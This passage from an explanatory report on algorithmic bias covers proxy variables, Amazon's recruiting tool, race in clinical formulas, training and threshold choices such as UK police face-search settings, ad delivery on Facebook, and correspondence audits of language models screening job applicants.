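If the bank lends to everyone who scores above 50 percent, it approves all of North and none of South. As a result, 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B get loans, so B does worse than it did under the biased loan officers. Deleting group membership did have some effect, because a model that used it would have scored all of A at 80 percent and all of B at 40, and the bank would have refused everyone in B.

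Several variables together can predict a person's group more accurately than any one of them. In this example, a guess based on postcode alone is correct 80 percent of the time. Suppose that 80 percent of each group also went to a type of school typical of that group, regardless of postcode. Then 340 people have both the postcode and the schooling typical of B, and 320 of them, or 94 percent, belong to B. If developers deleted postcode as well, the type of school would still indicate a person's group. Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that most data carry some mark of past bias, so developers may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased inputs.

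Coston found a strong case of this in American law school data. She trained a model to predict first-year law school grades using only admission test scores and undergraduate grades, but it distinguished white from non-white students far better than it distinguished students with high and low first-year grades. It ranked a white student above a non-white student 89 percent of the time, but ranked a student with better first-year grades above one with worse grades only 63 percent of the time. It distinguished men from women no better than chance. In these data, 93 percent of students were white and some records of non-white applicants were missing, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

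Unawareness, or leaving the protected characteristic out of the inputs, can work when the other inputs do not reveal the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers relabelled a quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy. Models did significantly worse for that group only where the images made it easy to tell the groups apart. Where they did not, the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), omitting the characteristic likewise reduced bias on every fairness measure when only the recorded target depended on it.

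### Amazon's recruiting tool

In a well-known case, Amazon tried to remove group signals from a recruiting model. According to Dastin's 2018 Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from some 50,000 terms in past applicants' résumés, and the tool rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

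Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but other words still carried information about sex. The tool favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Like the postcode, such verbs are a proxy, but nobody could have listed them all in advance.

The account relies on five anonymous sources. It does not specify how much the tool marked women down or what target it was trained to predict, although later writers often treat the case as an example of a model trained on past hiring decisions. Nobody outside Amazon tested the tool. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. No one has shown that a particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

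Amazon's reason for closing the project is also less clear than retellings suggest. Dastin's sources said that executives had lost hope for the project, that the tool was returning results almost at random, and that it might find new ways to discriminate. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the closure to the risk of discrimination, but Amazon might well have abandoned an unbiased tool that performed as badly.

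### When an input helps and when it harms

More information usually improves predictions, so developers often include every available input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can make predictions of the real outcome worse when the target is a biased proxy for it. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. Yet the same policing makes a future arrest more likely, so a model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will rate that person as the higher risk. Their rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the real outcome in the other.

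The researchers tested this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, with future cost as the target. One model used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and another used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients with serious future needs and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had. Real offending is harder to check, so the researchers had to simulate it in their criminal justice example. Whether to omit neighbourhood therefore depended on an assumption about crime that the data could not confirm.

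The same reasoning sometimes supports including a protected characteristic as an input. Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A, but $750 on patients in group B. A developer has properly measured the number of conditions and wants to predict it, using spending as an input. A patient who cost $3,000 that year has three conditions if she belongs to A and four if she belongs to B. A model that ignores group has to give both patients the same estimate, which will be too high for A or too low for B. Adding group membership makes both estimates correct.

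If the developer instead predicts spending from the number of conditions, adding group membership does harm. The model will predict $4,000 for a patient in A with four conditions and $3,000 for an equally ill patient in B, who may then miss out on extra care. Whether adding group membership makes the predictions fairer depends on the target.

Including group membership can also help when another input is measured less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, are less accurate for some racial groups and can miss dangerously low oxygen, according to research cited in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*. A model that receives the reading without information about the patient's skin cannot adjust for the error.

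Knowing a patient's group can also help when the target is biased. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a patient would be to receive a diagnosis if doctors diagnosed that patient's group as readily as a reference group. In simulations, 34 percent more cases occurred in the under-diagnosed group than an uncorrected model predicted. The correction reduced this excess to 2 percent.

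### Race in clinical formulas

Medicine has argued for years over whether to use race as an input, most prominently in estimating kidney function. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than white patients with the same creatinine level. A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys, so it can postpone specialist care. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites findings that these formulas overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in joining the transplant waiting list. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the formulas delayed access to transplants for years.

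Critics object that race is a social category and a poor measure of biology. Two people who both identify as Black may have little ancestry in common, yet the formula adjusts their results by the same factor. An average difference between groups may also come from poverty or worse treatment, and a formula that includes that difference can make the effects of discrimination look like normal physiology.

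Defenders of using race as an input argue that leaving it out can harm the patients that doing so is meant to protect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski's view that an input can help predict an illness without causing it. If one group tends to develop diabetes at a lower body weight than others, a formula that ignores group membership will miss some of that group's cases and send people from other groups for unnecessary tests.

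Each argument can be right for some formulas. The defence is strongest when the target is sound and a higher score leads to care, as in the diabetes example. It is weak when the target reflects unequal treatment, as cost does, because including race then helps the model reproduce that treatment more exactly. Better measurements can sometimes make race unnecessary. For example, Jeong and colleagues assessed kidney function using both creatinine and a second blood marker, cystatin C, in formulas with no race term.

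Many institutions have already moved away from race-based tools, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes. In July 2025 Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) warns that dropping these variables from Medicare's formula could change how well thousands of dialysis centres appear to perform, even if their care stays the same. The change would not show which ratings are fairer, because adjusting for race avoids blaming a centre for health differences that its patients bring with them but can also hide a centre's worse treatment of one group.

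### Labels made by people

Some targets are human judgments. Coston describes an algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned from past admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. The school's selectors had unintentionally set the algorithm's standard for a good applicant. Diagnoses are also partly judgments, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that social context and scarce resources can influence them.

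Developers also hire *annotators* to label data, for example by marking which online comments are insulting. Annotators often disagree, and developers commonly record the majority's answer as the truth. This works well if the disagreements are random mistakes, but badly if different groups of annotators interpret the same comments differently.

Suppose 90 percent of people in a minority find a certain phrase insulting, but only 20 percent of everyone else does. If the minority supplies a fifth of the annotators, about 34 percent of all annotators will object to the phrase, and a majority vote will label it harmless. If the minority supplies half, 55 percent will object and the label will change to insulting, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A model trained on the first set of labels will classify the phrase as harmless, and a test that uses labels from the same annotators will count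 this as correct.

Researchers could use blood tests to show that the recorded diagnoses were incomplete, but no such test can establish whether something is an insult, so somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. Companies face the same decision when they use people's ratings to train chatbots. Developers can at least keep each annotator's answer alongside the majority's, so that later users can see who disagreed. For some labels, they can ask the people being described, as Sony AI did when it had participants report their own skin tone and ancestry. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that semi-automated labels are especially likely to reinforce biases already in the data.

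## How training and decision thresholds introduce bias

Suresh and Guttag dispute the common claim that AI systems misbehave when their data are biased. One way to test the claim is to keep the data the same and change something else. If the gap between groups also changes, the data cannot be the whole explanation. Developers can change what training minimises, the kind of model and its size, and users can change the score threshold at which they act.

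### Minimising average error

Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error on the training records as low as possible. Each record counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose group A makes up 90 percent of the population and the model is wrong about 2 percent of its members, while group B makes up 10 percent and the model is wrong about 20 percent. The overall error rate is

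0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

As with the face programs in *Gender Shades*, a low overall figure hides a much higher error rate in one group.

The average also influences training. Suppose an adjustment lowers A's error rate to 1.5 percent and raises B's to 24 percent. Among 10,000 people, A would have 45 fewer errors and B 40 more. Overall error would fall to 3.75 percent, so training would favour the adjustment. With these group sizes, a one-percentage-point improvement for A outweighs any loss of less than nine points for B.

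The data may be accurate even though B supplies few of the records, because B may really be a tenth of the population. Developers can also reverse the result without collecting more data, by minimising the average of the two groups' error rates instead of the average over all people. The same adjustment then raises the figure from 11 to 12.75 percent, so training does not make it. This results in five more errors in total, and somebody has to decide whether the improvement for B is worth that.

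Choosing between finished models also favours large groups, because developers typically train several, compare them on records they had set aside, and keep the one with the lowest average error. The usual measures also give little information about which kind of error a model makes. Suresh and Guttag point out that minimising a standard measure of prediction error can produce more false positives than people would want in many settings.

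### One model for groups with different patterns

A conflict between groups arises only if the model cannot improve its predictions for one group without worsening them for the other. Aggregation bias, where a single model has to serve groups that need different models, often creates this conflict.

Suppose a blood value above 50 indicates a disease in group A, but a value above 40 indicates it in group B. In each group, 30 percent of people have values spread evenly between 40 and 50. A model trained on 900 people from A and 100 from B to minimize total errors with a single cut-off will set it at 50, which classifies everyone in A correctly but misses 30 sick people in B. A cut-off of 40 would classify everyone in B correctly but wrongly flag 270 healthy people in A.

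Balancing the data would not solve this. With 500 people from each group, every cut-off from 40 to 50 produces 150 errors, and moving the cut-off within that range only changes how those errors are divided between the groups. The model needs a separate cut-off for each group, which it can apply only if its inputs include group membership or something closely related to it. Suresh and Guttag therefore expect that methods designed to make predictions independent of group will probably not cure aggregation bias. They suggest letting the model learn separate patterns for each group alongside patterns common to all groups.

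The remedy requires someone to notice that the groups differ. In a study of Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, researchers hired people from the community to interpret the posts. These community members knew that certain emojis and hashtags had local meanings, which a model trained on all of Twitter would have missed.

### Compression and privacy

Engineers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to operate. One method, *pruning*, removes the internal connections that contribute least. The model tends to lose rare patterns first, because losing them barely lowers its average accuracy.

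In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues measured how pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, affected a program that recognised blond hair in pictures of celebrities. Few men in the collection are blond. With the same training pictures, heavy pruning changed overall accuracy little but raised the error rate for men far more than for women.

Methods that protect privacy can have a similar effect. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can change a model, so that nobody can easily tell from the model whether that person was in the training data. A standard technique caps each record's influence at every step of training and then adds random noise. If the noise is typically as large as the contribution of 50 records, it will slightly obscure a pattern shared by 900 people but may hide one shared by 60.

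Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a program to classify people's gender from photographs (*Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*, 2019). When trained with differential privacy, it was much less accurate for darker faces than for lighter ones, and the gap was wider than without it. It is hard to give people with unusual records both privacy and accuracy. They are often the easiest to identify, so they have the most to gain from privacy, but a model can work well for them only if their records influence it.

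### Equally accurate models with different victims

In the earlier example of 10,000 people in groups A and B, the first model made 180 errors about A and 200 about B. A second model trained on the same records might make 300 errors about A and 80 about B. Both models are wrong 380 times, or 3.8 percent of the time, but the error rate for B is 20 percent under the first and 8 percent under the second. Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* when many models have similar overall accuracy but make different errors. A developer who compares only average error has no reason to prefer either model, and may keep the one that finished training first.

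Such differences can come from chance alone. Training usually starts from random numbers, and a different start produces a somewhat different model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained a program to classify skin conditions, changing only these numbers. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, but their accuracy varied more on some skin types.

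Multiplicity weakens the common defence that unequal results were necessary for accuracy, because another model may be equally accurate and treat the groups more equally. Developers can search for such a model, though they are not guaranteed to find one for every task. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) also point out in *Model Multiplicity* that models with the same error rates for each group may still disagree about individuals, so an applicant may lose a loan because of an arbitrary choice between models.

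### The threshold in British police face searches

Police in the UK identify people from CCTV, phone and doorbell pictures by searching the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test published that December. Software from Cognitec compares the picture with the custody photographs and gives each one a similarity score. Police can set a threshold so that the software returns only photographs that score at or above it.

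The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 photographs. Nearly all of these were real custody pictures, and about 30,000 came from each of six groups. When the person was in the collection and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so by this measure it was almost perfect for everyone.

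The groups fared differently when the person searched for was not in the collection, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The table gives the percentage of these searches that returned at least one person, which is the false positive rate. The last row gives the percentage of searches for people in the collection that returned the right person.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
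|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| *Right person returned, everyone* | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |

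Every column uses the same software and photographs, and only the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. The figure for Black people comes almost entirely from women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

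Press reports said that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio applies at a threshold of 0.80, where the rate for white women is 0.1 percent, with a margin of error just as large. At 0.70, the ratio is less than five, but the gap is 57 percentage points instead of 10. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 increases the ratio, but it also spares far more Black women than white women a false match.

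A very high threshold creates a different inequality. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it returned the right person in 97.9 percent of searches for Asian people, 91.3 percent for white people and 86.9 percent for Black people. In this test, the software treated the groups most equally at 0.85, where the figures for Black and white people were nearly the same, at about 97 percent, and false matches were rare in every group.

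A false match harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, who is usually from the same group as the person in the search picture. Which groups are harmed therefore depends heavily on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women made up about 1 percent of arrests but would be 9 percent of the people wrongly returned at the top of the results. White men made up 69 percent of arrests but would be 29 percent of those wrongly returned. These estimates used the laboratory's balanced collection, which has a different mix of people from the police database.

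Police chiefs knew of the bias more than a year before the public did. Internal documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month, although its documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

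How much police lost by raising the threshold depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 lost only 2.4 percent of the right people and removed nearly all the false matches, which suggests that many of the missing leads were wrong. But the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. CCTV pictures are often blurred, so even correct matches may score low, and a high threshold would then discard more of them. Forces could have settled the question by recording how often leads at each score turned out to be right, since a count of leads alone includes false matches.

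The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police were using. The Home Office did say that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Inspectors later found that 74 percent of searches in the year to March 2026 had returned a possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a vendor's article. The figure recorded at the stricter setting was 14 percent.

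Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear of it until late November 2025, about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and police.

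The Home Office's main defence was that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police must find other evidence before they act. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The government asked the police inspectorate to examine the system, and a minister told Parliament that the inspectors would look for wrongful arrests (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

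The inspectors' report of November 2026 undermined that defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied on matches so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Officers also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The inspectors still found the software more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

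Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database was also running version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office chose to replace the software with a product from another company, Idemia. It had planned to test this product in operation in early 2026, but its 4 November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), said that forces could introduce it from 2027. The government also promised a law on police face recognition, compulsory independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

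The announcement described the new software as "highly accurate and without bias". According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the software found everyone it should have in the laboratory's test and made no false matches in any group, but only at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) also examined how false positives varied between groups below that range and how correct matches varied above it. If police forces again ask for more leads and get a lower threshold, the bias could return in the new software.

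### Who sees an advertisement

Social media companies make a similar choice continuously, without a person setting a threshold. An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and a goal such as clicks. Whenever a user opens the page, the platform runs an automatic auction among advertisements and favours the one with the best combination of price and predicted response.

The auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees an advertisement. Suppose an employer pays €1 for each click, and the platform predicts that 2.1 percent of men and 1.9 percent of women will click. The platform then expects to earn 2.1 cents from showing the advertisement to a man and 1.9 cents from showing it to a woman. If a rival advertisement would earn 2 cents from either, the platform shows the job only to men. Real auctions have many bidders and varying predictions, so the split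 is seldom this complete.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect by buying ads on Facebook. They gave ads for different jobs the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook delivered them. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75 percent Black. Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers used voter records to target white people in some regions and Black people in others, then inferred race from the region.

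To test whether Facebook was learning to skew ad delivery from users' reactions, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent. People saw a blank image, but software could still read the picture, and delivery was skewed much as it was with the visible pictures. Facebook's automatic image analysis was therefore enough to skew delivery before any user had reacted. Budget also mattered, because women were more expensive to reach and advertisements with very small budgets went more often to men.

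Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether platforms skew job ads by sex beyond what differences in qualifications could explain. They paired jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed by sex, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's delivery was still skewed by sex in the direction of the existing workforce. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, so it is not an unavoidable result of advertising jobs online.

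Two European equality bodies have since found that Meta, Facebook's owner, discriminated in this way. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated by sex when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights concluded that Meta's delivery system indirectly discriminated by sex and asked the company to correct it. Both cases drew on experiments in which the campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements without targeting either sex. Meta rejected the French finding, and neither decision is legally binding. Both bodies treated delivery as the platform's responsibility, even when the employer had asked to reach everyone.

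### Comparing the effects of data and developers

*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) used a field experiment to measure how data and developers each contribute to bias. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's math performance. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, whether they were reminded about bias, and whether they received technical advice on avoiding it. They then compared 8.2 million predictions with the real results of 20,000 people. They also changed details about the people in the inputs to see whether the predictions changed.

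Biased training data caused most of the bias. But a third of the benefit of better data came because engineers worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had good data. A company that improves its data may therefore credit the data with a gain that came partly from its engineers' effort. Because the engineers all received the same target to predict, the finding cannot show how much bias comes from choosing a target, setting a threshold as the police did, or optimising delivery as Meta did.

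Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities, or showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased algorithms. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions by engineers from different groups cancelled out some of the errors.

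## How bias arises in language models and how it is tested

A recruiter can screen applicants with a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by pasting in a résumé and asking in ordinary language whether to interview the applicant. The recruiter does not have to choose an outcome to predict or collect training data. Although the developer did not build the model for hiring, its answer may depend on the applicant's race, sex or age.

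### From web text to a hiring decision

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. In *pre-training*, developers collect and filter an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts this text well. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They usually start with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example requests with good answers. In *preference training*, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind these raters prefer. A company that uses the model then adds a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions such as "act as a hiring manager", and a user gives it a task, such as scoring a résumé. Bias can enter at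 any of these steps.

Web text is an obvious source of bias. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* notes that it over-represents some languages, cultures and perspectives, and that its volume makes these imbalances hard to measure. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the post-trained models did. Base models have had no post-training, so their bias must arise before that stage.

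The effect of filtering is less certain. A filter that deletes pages containing sexual words might also delete harmless pages on which gay people discuss their lives. To measure this effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on differently filtered versions of the same text, because comparing existing models cannot separate the filter's effect from that of the original text.

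### Correspondence audits

Most evidence on how language models treat job applicants comes from *correspondence audits*. Researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of race, sex or another trait, usually the name. If employers consistently prefer one version, the signal must be the reason. However, a name can also suggest an applicant's income or education, so an audit cannot fully separate race from class.

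The method comes from research on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

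Audits of language models are cheaper than audits of employers and can be more exact. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might become suspicious, but a researcher can submit both versions to a model in separate conversations and repeat the test thousands of times.

### A reversal between generations of models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time and used the system prompt to instruct it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or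 "no" to a phone interview.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. In the other 94 percent of pairs, the name did not change the decision. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 percent of the total. No later model significantly favoured White names.

| Model | Gap in callback rate, percentage points |
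|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 in favour of Black names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 in favour of Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 in favour of Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40 in favour of Black names (weak evidence) |
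| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names (weak evidence) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap |

The evidence for the Grok and Gemini gaps is weak because neither remains significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

Results for sex followed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma-4-31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and the remaining two showed no significant gap.

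Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was larger than that of human employers. They give Kline's result as a 1.6-point gap within employers, but other papers report 2.1 points, which would make the model and the employers about equally biased. The comparison is also inexact because Kline counted real employers' replies, whereas the models answered a prompt. The audit did not test commercial screening products such as Workday's, which are a different kind of system.

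An average gap can hide how often a name changes the result for individual applicants. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Its 3.01-point gap implies that it favored the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White-named applicant in about 1,460. Many applicants in both groups would therefore have lost an interview because of their name, but most of these losses cancel out in the average.

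Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. They compared finished models, which also differ in size and training text, and only one of the 14 was from 2023. Size may matter too, since the small Llama model had the largest gap and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

### Testing the post-training explanation

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, made this comparison for ten pairs of models. They wrote résumés for 177 US occupations and added a block of text stating the applicant's sex and race and whether the applicant reported a disability. Each model then chose between two applicants.

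The reported figures imply that being Black increased an applicant's odds of selection by about 2 percent in the base models and 10 percent after post-training. The advantage for women rose from about 3 to 13 percent, and the disadvantage for disabled applicants grew from about 3 to 8 percent.

These multiples may overstate the change in the models' preferences. The base models barely responded to qualifications either, and a model that chooses almost at random will show little bias even if its training text contains a great deal. Post-training increased the weight the models gave to education, experience and skills by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 4.5. Relative to these qualifications, race and sex gained only a little weight, and disability lost some.

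*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar test on ten other pairs of models, but with race and sex signalled through Kline's names. On average, post-training shifted decisions towards Black-named applicants by 1.5 points. Almost all of this shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions had favoured White names by about 7 points, while their post-trained versions showed almost no racial gap.

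The two studies may disagree because they used different signals of race. Post-training might teach a model to respond to an explicit statement of race while barely changing how it treats names. Neither study included GPT-3.5-turbo, so the cause of the reversal Gao found is unproven. Still, the Gemma and Granite results show that post-training can remove a bias against Black names.

Post-training can also add a bias. Bone and colleagues signalled age by graduation year and compared applicants under 35 with applicants over 45. Post-training made models less favourable to older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The developer of one model, Olmo, had published versions from several stages of post-training. Olmo's base version chose older applicants 5 points less often than younger ones, and supervised fine-tuning widened this gap to 10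 points. Preference training and a final stage of training hardly changed it.

Olmo is only one model, but this result is a reason not to attribute every effect of post-training to raters. The example answers used in fine-tuning can also contain bias. Wang and colleagues found that, among Olmo's fine-tuning examples on safety, those advocating equality covered disability 40 percent less often than race. This might explain why disabled applicants fared worse, but the researchers did not test this by retraining the model with more such examples about disability. Neither study compared human raters with AI raters, so there is little basis for saying which kind introduces more bias.

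Post-training also makes models agree more with one another. Bone and colleagues counted applicants whom at least nine of the ten models rejected more often than they accepted. The share was 5.6 percent among base models and 17.3 percent among post-trained models. Most of the increase came from better agreement about qualifications, but the post-trained rate was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. When people do the hiring, an applicant rejected by one biased employer can try another, but this helps less if the next employer uses a model with the same bias.

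### An audit that found no significant gaps

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the form of the question determines which bias an audit finds. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

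The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the three fields, they took 12 profiles and varied only the name, using 40 names that signalled sex and race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. In some rankings, all four applicants had the same profile, while in others the researchers mixed profiles of different quality to disguise the test.

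The researchers made 36 comparisons in the main analysis, one for each combination of three fields, four group contrasts and three question formats. Even if no real gaps existed, the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each comparison would produce about two apparent gaps. After they corrected for this, none of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant. The reversal did not appear in any field.

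A result like this is only as good as the test's ability to find a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of the triage rankings to check. They recovered a planted gap of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. They also decided in advance which sizes they wanted to rule out, based on the gaps in the charity study:

- For ratings, they could rule out an average difference between Black and White names as large as the charity study's 0.09 points on the five-point scale. The estimate for hiring was 0.047 points in favour of Black names, so a smaller advantage remains possible.
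- For rankings in hiring, 12,000 extra rankings slots allowed them to rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is below the charity study's largest penalty of 0.067.
- For rankings in lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties larger than 0.132 and 0.232 places. A penalty as large as the charity study's could exist there without the test detecting it.

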